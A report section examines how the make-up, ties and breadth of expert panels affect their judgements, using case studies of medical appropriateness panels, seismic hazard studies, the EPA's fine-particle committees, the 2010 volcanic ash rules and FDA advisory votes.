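### How much similar panels disagree

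A difference between a surgical panel and a mixed one means little if two mixed panels would have differed just as much. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, measured how much mixed panels disagree with each other. They randomly selected experts nominated by specialty societies to form three nine-member panels on treatments that restore blood flow to the heart, and three more on hysterectomy (removal of the womb). The three panels in each set had the same mix of specialties and rated the same scenarios.

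Any two of the heart panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate in 94 to 96 per cent of scenarios. For hysterectomy the figures were 88, 70 and 74 per cent. High agreement can be misleading, though, when one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of scenarios on which the panels agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two panels each picked 5 per cent of scenarios at random and called them inappropriate, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent of the list. Actual agreement of 95 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

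Shekelle and colleagues measured agreement between panels using kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.52 for inappropriate heart treatment and 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomy. The heart panels agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.83, when they judged which treatment was necessary. Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable where the research is stronger, as it was for heart treatment. The raw percentages of agreement fit that suggestion, but the nearly equal kappas for inappropriate treatment do not.

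When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to people who had had the procedures, the share of cases that counted as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent between panels, and the share that counted as necessary varied by 20 per cent. The researchers called the method "far from perfect" and advised against using it alone to direct the care of individual patients, although they thought it could help compare whole populations. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) judged its use for comparing populations more favourably in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*.

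Small panels are part of the problem, and few drafting panels have even 20 members. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* reports an analysis of repeated samples drawn from existing surveys, in which participants answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Samples of 60 to 80 participants were enough to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the results, while samples of 20 to 30 from a single subgroup reproduced 64 to 77 per cent.

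The English experiment allows a rough comparison between the effect of membership and this background noise. After adjustment for profession and the other recorded factors, participants' general leanings had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and their ratings of single scenarios varied around those leanings with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The difference between two nine-member panels' average ratings of one scenario would then have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, even if the panels had the same mix of professions. Swapping three GPs for three mental health professionals would raise the average rating of cognitive behavioural therapy by 0.4 points, less than half of that noise. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios cancels much of the variation between single ratings and reduces the noise to just under 0.4 points, about the size of the swap's effect. Replacing a panel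 of nine GPs with nine mental health professionals would raise the average by 1.2 points, which exceeds the noise in both cases.

These calculations assume that the panels are random draws and that they average their ratings instead of taking the median. They still suggest that a few new seats will seldom have a visible effect on one assumption, although filling a panel from a single profession can.

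### Self-interest or knowledge?

Doctors who perform a procedure might rate it highly because they earn money or standing from it, or because they know better than anyone else what it can do. The first explanation is a reason for a standards body to limit practitioners' seats, and the second is a reason to add more.

Differences in knowledge of the published research can't explain much of the gap, because the RAND/UCLA method gives every panellist the same literature review. The vascular surgeons still differed from their colleagues in the final ratings. They may have known things that aren't in any review, such as how patients recover in practice. But their clinical experience can also mislead them, because surgeons see more of the patients who had operations than of those who did well without one.

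The knowledge explanation fits the heart panel less well. Surgeons and cardiologists treat the same disease, and each group favoured the treatment it performs. They can't both be right about which treatment deserves the higher rating for the same patient. Self-interest would produce this pattern, since the two professions compete for patients, but the pattern could also arise if each group simply trusts the technique it knows.

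In England, the mental health professionals preferred cognitive behavioural therapy but rated brief psychodynamic therapy lower than the GPs did, although both are talking therapies. The researchers had recruited some of these professionals through the British Association of Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapists, so loyalty to a school of therapy may explain the result better than money does. Greater knowledge is a poor explanation, because groups that included these specialists agreed with the research findings less often.

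Employers seem to matter too. Relias Media's *Physicians give mixed angiography ratings* describes a survey in which 1,000 internists, family doctors and cardiologists in five American states rated coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, for 20 types of patient. Cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it higher than those who did not. Doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also rated it higher for uncomplicated cases. Doctors who worked for health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee and so lose money on extra procedures, rated it lower. Financial interest could explain all three differences. Doctors in New York also gave lower ratings than others, but local habit seems a more likely reason for that.

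Hutchings and Raine report that people whose own performance would be judged by a set of criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were. They may have wanted an easier test, or they may have noticed flaws that outsiders missed.

Later trials can show whether a panel was right. When a carotid surgery panel met in 1984, researchers had completed only one randomised trial of the operation. Six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, these confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30 per cent of the operations surgeons performed, and contradicted none. The comparison used the panel's combined ratings, so it doesn't show whether the surgeons or the other members were closer to the truth.

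On balance, the results fit attachment to one's own methods better than they fit superior knowledge. It is unclear how much of that attachment comes from income and how much from training, and studies of industry payments are better placed to isolate the effect of income. Another way to separate the explanations is to ask experts what they expect to happen as well as what they recommend. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, compared a panel's overall ratings for 45 carotid scenarios with ratings calculated from the same experts' estimates of specific outcomes. If surgeons and other doctors predict the same number of strokes but still recommend different treatment, better information about strokes won't resolve their disagreement.

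### Applying the results to engineering

An engineer who has spent a career on one way of modelling waves may also trust its results more than a geologist does, even with no financial stake in them. The medical experiments suggest that giving panel members the same papers and running the meeting well would narrow that difference but not remove it. They also show that it is useful to record each member's private rating and field, because a published consensus can hide a split between professions.

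The direction of the bias doesn't transfer as easily from medical panels to panels on sea walls. A surgeon who favours her own procedure will recommend more surgery, while a port company that has to pay for a sea wall gains from a lower one. The company's engineers are more like the people who criticised the criteria for judging their own performance. Medical panellists were also told to ignore cost, which panels on sea walls often argue about.

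These experiments also provide little evidence about whether broad panels notice more hazards. The researchers wrote the scenarios first, and most comparisons measured how different people rated the same list. The carotid panel's list grew from 675 scenarios to 864, which shows that discussion can lengthen a list, but not that a mixed panel would add more scenarios than a narrow one.

Medical panels also get far more feedback. Surgeons perform common operations thousands of times a year, and a randomised trial can eventually test a panel's ratings. A coastal engineer may never see the flood she designs a wall to withstand. If panels with the same make-up can differ as much as the hysterectomy panels did, two equally qualified panels could plausibly choose different design floods for the same coast.

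*Influence of projected complication rates on estimated appropriate use rates*, by Matchar, Oddone and colleagues, describes a panel that rated carotid surgery under several different rates of death and stroke around the time of the operation. The panel did not have to settle on one rate before judging the surgery. This refinement of the medical method would suit engineers well. A sea wall panel could say which height it would accept if a five-metre flood came once in 100, 300 or 1,000 years, and leave the choice among those frequencies to geologists outside the panel.

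## When two panels answered the same safety question

Two panels seldom answer the same safety question outside the laboratory, because a second panel costs money and may only lead to a dispute. It has happened with earthquake hazard and air pollution, and something close to it happened with volcanic ash.

### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s, two organisations estimated how strongly earthquakes might shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, worked for the plants' regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research body, worked for the plants' owners. Both published their results in 1989.

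Large earthquakes are so rare in this region that scientists do not understand well what causes them, as Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explain. Both organisations therefore relied on expert opinion, which entered the calculation in two places. Earth scientists drew zones on a map and judged how often earthquakes occur in each zone and how large they can get. Models of ground motion then predicted how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. The expected number of times a year that shaking at a plant exceeds some level $a$ is

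$$\lambda(a)=\sum_i \nu_i\,P_i(a),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the number of earthquakes a year in zone $i$, and $P_i(a)$ is the chance that one of them shakes the plant harder than $a$, averaged over the sizes and locations it might have.

Suppose that only one zone matters, that it produces one sizeable earthquake a century, and that 1 in 500 of these would shake the plant harder than it can withstand. Such shaking would then have a yearly rate of 0.01 × 0.002, or once in 50,000 years. If another expert draws the edge of the zone closer to the plant, the chance might rise to 1 in 50 and the rate to once in 5,000 years. Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives a hazard curve, which plots each level against the yearly rate at which it is exceeded. An engineer can choose an acceptable rate and read the design basis off the curve.

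Each combination of opinions produces its own curve, so someone has to combine the curves. Livermore questioned its experts individually, in separate rounds for earthquake sources and ground motion, and its own team combined their answers. EPRI grouped its earth scientists into teams and questioned each team. For ground motion, EPRI's analysts developed a set of models themselves and weighted each one.

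At most of the sites, the medians of the two studies were fairly close, but the means differed significantly. Budnitz and colleagues write that the gap had important implications for policy and caused "considerable consternation".

### How one expert can move the mean

Estimates of a rare event's probability can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and the highest ones then largely determine the mean. In this invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth expert gives the estimate in the left-hand column.

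| Fifth expert's estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125,000 |

When five experts' risk estimates are averaged, one estimate a hundred times higher than the other four raises the mean about 21-fold, while one a hundred times lower reduces it by only a fifth. According to Budnitz and colleagues, a single indefensibly high estimate has outweighed all the others in some real studies and produced a figure that not even the outlying expert thought representative of the field.

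A wide spread of opinion has the same effect even without an outlier. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1024-92* (1992), a standard for the department's own nuclear sites, notes that Livermore's estimates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. For such a distribution,

$$\text{mean} = \text{median}\times e^{s^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. If two studies have the same median, but $s$ is 1 in one and 2 in the other, their means differ by a factor of about 4.5. The department found that Livermore had used more ground-motion models than EPRI and that these covered a large range of opinion, while EPRI's estimates were skewed strongly towards low probabilities. That could produce close medians and distant means, whether or not any one ground-motion expert was responsible.

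Budnitz and colleagues suggest weighting an outlying view by the share of the whole field that holds it. If the worried expert in the example admits that only one specialist in a hundred would agree with her, her weight falls from a fifth to a hundredth and the mean falls to about 1 in 50,000.

This protects a standard from an eccentric, but it could also silence the only expert with important evidence. A geologist who has just found an old flood deposit may be the only expert in a hundred who believes the flood happened. Budnitz and colleagues allow for this by defining an outlier as someone who cannot support an unusual view with solid data or reasoning. But the person running the panel and the colleagues she disagrees with judge her reasoning.

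### Did different experts cause the gap?

The membership of the two studies explains little of the gap. The U.S. Department of Energy found that some experts took part in both and that the values they supplied broadly overlapped. It attributed the difference mainly to how each study elicited and measured the experts' uncertainty, especially about which model to use. The committee that Budnitz chaired also blamed procedure more than earth science. Its report led to a formal procedure for eliciting and combining expert opinions.

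Sponsorship is a more plausible influence. A lower hazard estimate saves plant owners money, and EPRI's estimates leaned towards low probabilities. If the owners' interests had biased the experts, though, EPRI's typical estimates should also have been lower than Livermore's, but the medians differed much less than the means. A sponsor's interests could still have affected the result through EPRI's analysts, who developed and weighted the ground-motion models. The independence of the person who combines the opinions may matter as much as that of the experts.

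No explanation has completely satisfied specialists. Budnitz's committee chose to recommend better methods rather than search the two studies for errors. Its sponsors included both EPRI and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had paid for the rival studies. Each could accept criticism of procedure more easily than criticism of its own results. The committee's explanation may well be right, but the committee did not test it by running the same experts through both procedures.

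EPRI Journal reports that EPRI later joined the commission and the Department of Energy in a single study of earthquake sources to replace its 1989 work. A joint study costs less and avoids a public dispute, but it leaves no second result to show how much the answer depends on choices made during the study.

### A dismissed panel and the limit for fine particles

The panels' membership differed much more in a dispute over air pollution. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to enter the lungs and the bloodstream. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits their annual average concentration, and in 2018 the limit was 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the science and advises the agency's head, the Administrator, on whether to change the limit.

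Seven people can't cover all the relevant fields, so the agency had also formed a panel of specialists on particles in November 2015. It dismissed them by press release on 10 October 2018. Fifteen of the specialists protested in the Environmental Protection Network's *CASAC Review of EPA’s Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter* (2018), a letter to the committee's chair. Eight of the fifteen had served on the official committee, two as its chair.

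According to Common Dreams (2019), the official committee then continued the review alone, although it had acknowledged that it lacked the expertise. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS comments on EPA review of particulate matter standard* (2019) makes the same criticism on behalf of lung specialists. Most of the committee's members nevertheless advised keeping the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it in 2020.

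Members of the dismissed panel met again on 10 October 2019, exactly a year after they were dismissed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting. *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* (Reilly, 2019) reported that the panel was heading towards an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms and a daily limit of 25 to 30, down from 35. On 22 October, all twenty scientists issued a consensus letter, announced in *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019).

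This is an unusually close comparison. Both groups were reviewing the same standard in the same month, with access to the same published research.

### Where the two groups parted

Experts advising on a pollution limit must decide at least three things: whether the pollutant causes harm at concentrations below the current limit, whether that harm makes the limit inadequate, and what the new limit should be.

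The two groups disagreed on the first of these judgments. Many studies had found more deaths in places with more fine particles, even where the air met the limit. Most of the official committee doubted that these studies established cause and effect, because places with dirtier air can differ in other ways that affect health. The dismissed panel thought the evidence was strong enough to act on. The Thoracic Society agreed with the dismissed panel, citing studies that found illness and deaths at concentrations below 10 micrograms.

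The dismissed members also criticized the EPA's draft review of the science. In the Environmental Protection Network's *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019), they said that it needed numerous revisions and should explain its judgments about causes more transparently. But they did not conclude that the limit should stay the same.

In 2021 a new Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the official committee and appointed another. The agency said it wanted to return to a balanced group of experts, and it restored specialist panels to support the committee, according to Enviro-Net. The new committee then reviewed the same limit.

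| Panel | Is a limit of 12 adequate? | Limit advised (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Official committee, 2019 | Yes, according to most members | 12 |
| Dismissed specialists, 2019 | No | 8 to 10 |
| Committee renewed in 2021 | No, unanimously | 8 to 10 (majority); 10 to 11 (minority) |

*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the renewed committee's members agreed that the limit was inadequate and disagreed only about how far to lower it.

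More data might not settle that second disagreement. The Thoracic Society described the relation between particles and harm as linear even at low concentrations. If each microgram removed prevents about the same amount of harm, the data contain no threshold at 8, 9 or 10 below which the air is safe, so the choice depends on how much remaining risk a panel will accept.

### Breadth, ties or politics?

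The dismissal narrowed the range of expertise in the review, and the resulting advice was less strict than what the specialists advised. That fits the idea that the official committee kept the old limit because it lacked expertise. A committee without enough specialists in the health effects of pollution may struggle to judge whether many imperfect studies add up to a convincing case.

The difference could also have come from selection. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* describes allegations that Louis Anthony Cox, the consultant who chaired the 2019 committee, had taken money from a large oil lobbying group for his research. The dismissed specialists also had reasons to disagree with the agency, which had just publicly removed them. They reconvened under a group that campaigns for stronger rules, and members who cared less about the outcome might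 not have taken part, although the number who signed the consensus letter makes this less of a concern.

The majority of the renewed committee chose the same range as the specialists, which gives the specialists' view some support. But it isn't an independent replication, because an Administrator who disagreed with his predecessor had chosen the committee's members, and the committee could draw on research published after 2019. Two members, James Boylan and Mark Frampton, had also served on the dismissed committee, and they joined the renewed committee's unanimous finding that 12 was inadequate. Their individual advice in the two reviews is better evidence about the effect of new research than the committees' overall advice, because the people stayed the same.

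The EPA set the limit at 9 in 2024. The following January, a new administration dismissed all the committee's members by email, saying it was "resetting" the membership (Michigan Public, 2025). The EPA said the reset would reverse the politicisation of its advisory committees under the previous administration.

In March 2026 the EPA appointed seven members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, with Cox again as chair. The EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) describes them as experts from a broad range of disciplines. One works at a retina clinic, two work for state environmental agencies, one works for the steelmaker Nucor, and one works for Orion Engineered Carbons. Cox is from Cox Associates, and the remaining member, Stanley Young, is from CGStat. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory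 Committee* calls Cox and Young "eminent figures" and says both have ties to the association.

The two members who work for manufacturers, however able, lack independence as this report defines it, because limits on particles affect their employers' plants. The state officials have a different tie, since their agencies must carry out the limits that the EPA sets. Critics have focused on the panel's range of expertise. In July 2026 former members and two advocacy groups asked for a specialist panel on each pollutant and for members with strong credentials in fields such as toxicology and epidemiology (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting*, 2026). Some dismissed advisers have set up a parallel committee under the same two groups, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. The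 EPA may therefore again receive two sets of advice on one question.

The limit stayed the same after the committee changed. The EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own 2024 rule, siding with a challenge from industry groups and 25 states. In June 2026 the court unanimously refused and kept the limit at 9 (Associated Press, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). It rejected, among other arguments, the claim that the agency should have weighed the costs to business. Lawrence's *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court* (2026) reports that disputes over how to implement the limit continue.

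Administrators of both parties have acted as if membership matters. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that courts give the committee's advice so much weight that following it nearly guarantees a rule will survive a legal challenge. An Administrator who wants a different limit therefore has a strong incentive to find different advisers first. It adds that repeated replacements could lead judges to trust the committee less.

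The particle dispute is good evidence that different panels reach different assumptions from the same research, but much weaker evidence that breadth was the cause, because each Administrator changed the members' disciplines, ties and probable opinions at the same time. If the 2026 committee recommends returning to 12, the link between membership and advice will look stronger, but it will still be unclear which of those changes affected the advice.

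### Volcanic ash and the engine makers

Sometimes only experts with ties to industry have the knowledge a panel needs, as was the case with aircraft engine makers in April 2010.

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent up a plume of ash on 14 April 2010, which the wind carried over Britain and northern Europe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had standing instructions to avoid all ash. Kelleher (2010), head of airworthiness at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, writes in *Report of Proceedings* that air traffic services had built this advice into their safety systems. Its "zero tolerance" of ash led directly to the restrictions on flights. British airspace stayed closed from noon on 15 April until 10 p.m. on 20 April, according to the aviation magazine AIN (2010).

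The airspace reopened under a different rule that let aircraft fly through thinner ash. The Civil Aviation Authority and engine manufacturers agreed on a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air (Institution of Mechanical Engineers, 2010). At first the authority kept a 60-mile buffer around the densest ash, but it dropped the buffer on 11 May.

The old rule was based on the assumption that no amount of ash was safe to fly through, and the new one on the assumption that engines could cope with a certain concentration. Only the manufacturers knew in detail how their engines behaved. That alone does not show that ICAO adopted an overcautious rule because no engine maker was involved.

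### Did the makers' absence explain the old rule?

That explanation works only if the makers knew of a safe concentration that the people who wrote the rule did not know about. The speed of the change supports this somewhat, because nobody could have designed and completed a new programme of engine tests between 15 and 20 April. The makers must have drawn mostly on knowledge they already had, which someone could have asked them for before the eruption.

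But that knowledge was incomplete. Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, later wrote that the urgency of 2010 led the industry to adopt ash concentrations as a guide before it thoroughly understood what they represented or what using them would involve. *Operations in the presence of volcanic contamination*, published by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives a similar account. Airworthiness rules did not specify how much ash an aircraft must withstand, and there was no clear threshold for a hazardous concentration. An engine maker on the drafting panel might therefore have supported the instruction to avoid all ash.

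The rule had also been cheap to follow. In most earlier eruptions, as the Institution of Mechanical Engineers points out, airlines could fly around the ash while regulators closed the affected airspace. A detour takes some extra fuel and time, so neither airlines nor manufacturers had much reason to pay for research into how much ash an engine can tolerate. In 2010, high-altitude winds spread the ash across almost all of Europe, and regulators following the same rule closed most of the continent's major airports. Avoiding ash became far more expensive, although engines could tolerate no more of it than before.

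It is unclear whether engine makers were absent when ICAO drew up its guidance, but a panel that included them could also reasonably have chosen zero tolerance when detours were cheap and the evidence was poor. The makers' participation better explains why regulators could agree on a number within days once they needed one. An independent panel of meteorologists and pilots could have reported that the closure was expensive, but it would have had little basis for choosing 2 milligrams over 0.2 or 20.

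The makers' interests also conflicted. Their customers were losing money every day and wanted to fly, which gave the makers a reason to recommend a high limit. But a maker whose engine failed in ash it had declared safe would face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, which was a reason to recommend a low one. A port company that pays for a sea wall has no such reason for caution unless it must also pay for flood damage.

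### What the threshold assumed instead

Enforcing a limit of 2 milligrams requires knowing how much ash is in the air, while a rule against all ash requires knowing only where it is. Forecasters had to estimate the amount with a computer model of how ash spreads, and AIN reported that the airlines and the Civil Aviation Authority argued publicly about the modelling. If the true concentration were three times the forecast, an aircraft cleared to fly through 1.5 milligrams would meet 4.5, more than twice the limit, even if the engine makers had chosen the right limit.

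Bringing in the engine makers helped settle how much ash an engine could tolerate, but it also made accurate ash forecasts more important, and those depended on atmospheric scientists. The UK Civil Aviation Authority later described work to correct the forecasts with measurements from research aircraft and ground-based lasers. It also said that engines were unlikely to become much more tolerant of ash in the short to medium term.

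Regulators have since moved away from relying on a single number. Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA) removed a reference to the makers' ash tolerance levels when it revised its advice in *SIB 2010-17R4*. ICAO (2021) advises that an airline should ask the makers of its aircraft and engines how ash affects them, and that a regulator should not stop an airline from flying through forecast ash if the airline has shown it can do so safely. In Britain, the airline sets out its evidence in a safety case, which needs the regulator's acceptance, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. The airline, which loses money when its aircraft are grounded, now proposes the safety assumption using the makers' knowledge, and the regulator has to know enough about engines to recognise a bad one.

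## Statistical studies of members' ties and seats

Researchers can partly separate the effect of membership from the peculiarities of any one panel if they have data on hundreds of panels, including each panel's members, their ties to companies and their votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, has some of the best such records. It often asks an advisory committee of outside experts about a drug, and the members usually vote after an official reads out a statement of their financial ties.

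These drug committees are review panels, and their votes are only analogous to safety standards in the engineering sense. A drug committee judges one product on existing evidence, while a drafting panel writes a rule for products and events that nobody has seen yet. Limits on chemicals in workplace air are closer to engineering standards, but the data on them are poorer.

### Votes on drugs

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voter disclosed a financial tie, most often consulting work or an investment. To test whether ties were associated with votes, they compared voters at the same meeting, who had judged the same drug on the same evidence. Voters with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to favour the drug as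 voters without one. For example, if 60 per cent of voters without ties favoured a drug, 66 per cent of those with ties would.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker from members who also had ties to its competitors. She reports her results as odds ratios, where the odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise a 60 per cent chance of a yes vote (odds of 1.5) to about 69 per cent (odds of about 2.2).

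The last column of the table converts both studies' results to the same scale.

| Study | Voter's ties | Reported effect | Uncertainty | Chance of a yes, if 60% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Any affected company | Relative risk 1.10 | 95% interval 1.03 to 1.17 | 66% |
| Lurie and colleagues | A competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | 95% interval 1.12 to 1.28 | 72% |
| Lurie and colleagues | The drug's maker | Relative risk 0.74 | 95% interval 0.39 to 1.39 | 44% |
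| Pham-Kanter | The maker only | Odds ratio 1.49 | p = 0.03 | 69% |
| Pham-Kanter | The maker and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | p = 0.48 | 64% |
| Pham-Kanter | Advisory board of the maker only | Odds ratio 4.97 | p = 0.005 | 88% |

Voters with ties to a competitor favoured the drug even though its approval would usually hurt the competitor, so simple self-interest doesn't explain their votes. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie to industry may be a sign of a friendlier attitude to industry in general. Their estimate for ties to the drug's maker is based on only 11 meetings, and its interval is wide enough to include a strong lean for or against the drug.

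Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties to the maker are associated with bias and that mixed ties are not. However, her figures do not rule out a similar bias among members with mixed ties, because they imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 she found for exclusive ties. Ties to several rival firms may cancel out, but the data are not enough to establish this. Her result for advisory boards is the most striking, although a company may invite people onto its board because they already think well of its drugs.

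The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers almost the same years and reports no significant difference. Of the experts with ties, 64.2 per cent voted for approval, against 62.6 per cent of those without. How it groups ties may account for some of the disagreement. It reports that from 2002 to 2012 about 89 per cent of conflicts involved a competitor and 25 per cent involved the drug's maker. These figures add up to about 114 per cent, which implies that more than half of the conflicts involving the maker also involved a competitor. A comparison of everyone tied to the maker would therefore dilute any effect of ties to the maker alone.

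The researchers also had ties. Lurie's team worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the Searle institute's board of overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline.

### Whether the result would have changed

Both studies also recounted the votes without the members who had ties, with similar results. Lurie and colleagues found that the recount would not have changed the winning side at any meeting. In the Searle institute's sample of 416 drugs, removing every member with a tie changed five results, three in the drug's favour and two against it.

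Lurie's team gave some weight to the size of the majorities. Excluding voters with ties would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. But most of that difference arises because removing votes for a drug shrinks its margin, whether or not the voters had ties. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and any three members are excluded, the margin falls from 12 to 9, and many of the votes in the sample were unanimously in favour.

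A small difference in how members with ties vote will rarely change a committee's decision. In a committee of 13, about the typical number of voters in Lurie's study, nine members without ties might each have a 60 per cent chance of voting for a drug, and four with ties a 66 per cent chance. The ties would then add about a quarter of a vote on average. If the members vote independently, the chance of a majority for the drug would rise from about 77 to 81 per cent. That would matter over hundreds of drugs, but an observer of any one meeting couldn't detect it.

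Members' ties can decide a vote when opinion is split and many members have them. Lurie's sample did not include a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for the other members. Without the members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

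A recount that leaves out members with ties can't remove any influence their comments had on other members' votes. It also leaves their seats empty, whereas an actual rule against ties would fill them with other people. Lurie's team looked for a wider influence by testing whether committees with a larger share of conflicted voters favoured drugs more often, and found no relationship.

The evidence is more consistent for people who speak at the meetings but don't vote. A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), found mixed evidence on members' votes, but found that speakers from the public with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. Companies partly choose these speakers, and Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown one in.

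### Guidelines and definitions

Clinical guidelines are more like standards than votes are, because a panel writes a text that other doctors then follow. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies of guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews. Guidelines whose authors had financial ties recommended the drug or device 1.26 times as often as other guidelines. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with no effect. Combining all four types of document gave the same estimate with a narrower interval, 1.09 to 1.44, but the team had not planned that analysis.

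Fifteen of the 21 studies handled confounding poorly. They compared documents about different drugs or different patients, and experts may be more likely to have ties to companies in fields where drugs work well, because companies do more research there. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, whose authors often urge readers to consider conflicts of interest, acknowledges that the influence of these conflicts on recommendations remains uncertain.

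Comparing answers to the same question avoids part of this problem. Two of the reviewed studies each compared a guideline whose authors had ties with one whose authors had none. In both, only the guideline whose authors had ties recommended the drug. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* reports that on one question before a Japanese panel on gout and high uric acid, members with ties voted against drug treatment slightly more often, with all eight opposed compared with 16 of the 18 without ties. All of these samples are very small.

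Ties to industry are also common on the panels that define diseases and so determine who counts as a patient. According to *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, three companies that sell blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created the category "pre-hypertension". Without a comparable panel free of ties, it is impossible to tell whether the ties affected the definition.

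There is less evidence on breadth. In a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels that included a radiologist were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, with an interval of 0.92 to 4.77. The direction matches the experiments in which doctors favoured their own procedures. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so including them changes a panel's independence as well as its range of expertise.

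*Drivers of the opioid crisis* examines guidelines from the peak years of opioid prescribing and finds six in which fewer than 10 per cent of the panel had expertise in addiction. It treats this as evidence that the organisers excluded likely opponents. The organisers may just not have thought to invite addiction specialists, but either way the panels had few members whose work would have shown them the harm.

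### Limits on chemicals in workplace air

A committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a voluntary association, sets Threshold Limit Values. Each is a concentration of a chemical in the air to which the committee believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm. After the US Congress passed a workplace safety act in 1970, almost all of the committee's 1968 list became enforceable federal law, and many other countries based their own limits on its values.

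For *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Castleman and Ziem read the committee's published reasons for its limits. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the fewer than 600 chemicals, and that it was the only basis for the limits on 15 of these. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material. The committee's longtime chairman, Herbert Stokinger, told them that some of it had arrived by telephone.

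Company scientists also worked on the limits directly. From 1970 the committee included representatives of the chemical makers Dow and DuPont, listed as consultants, and its minutes for 1972 to 1976 show that they were mainly responsible for documenting major products of their own employers. A Dow toxicologist, for example, was responsible for vinyl chloride, which researchers later showed to cause cancer. Hervey Elkins, a state health official on the committee, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action. If he was right, a lack of knowledge does not explain those recommendations.

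These findings show that companies had the opportunity to influence the limits, but not how much any limit changed as a result. Measuring that would require comparing the limits that company staff handled with those that other members handled for similar chemicals.

A company could also affect a limit without a seat on the committee. According to a 1966 DuPont memo quoted by Castleman and Ziem (1994) in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, reporting data to the committee was particularly important where the company felt a limit was too low. If companies mostly send evidence for raising limits, even a committee with no ties to them will set limits too high.

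### People harmed below the limit

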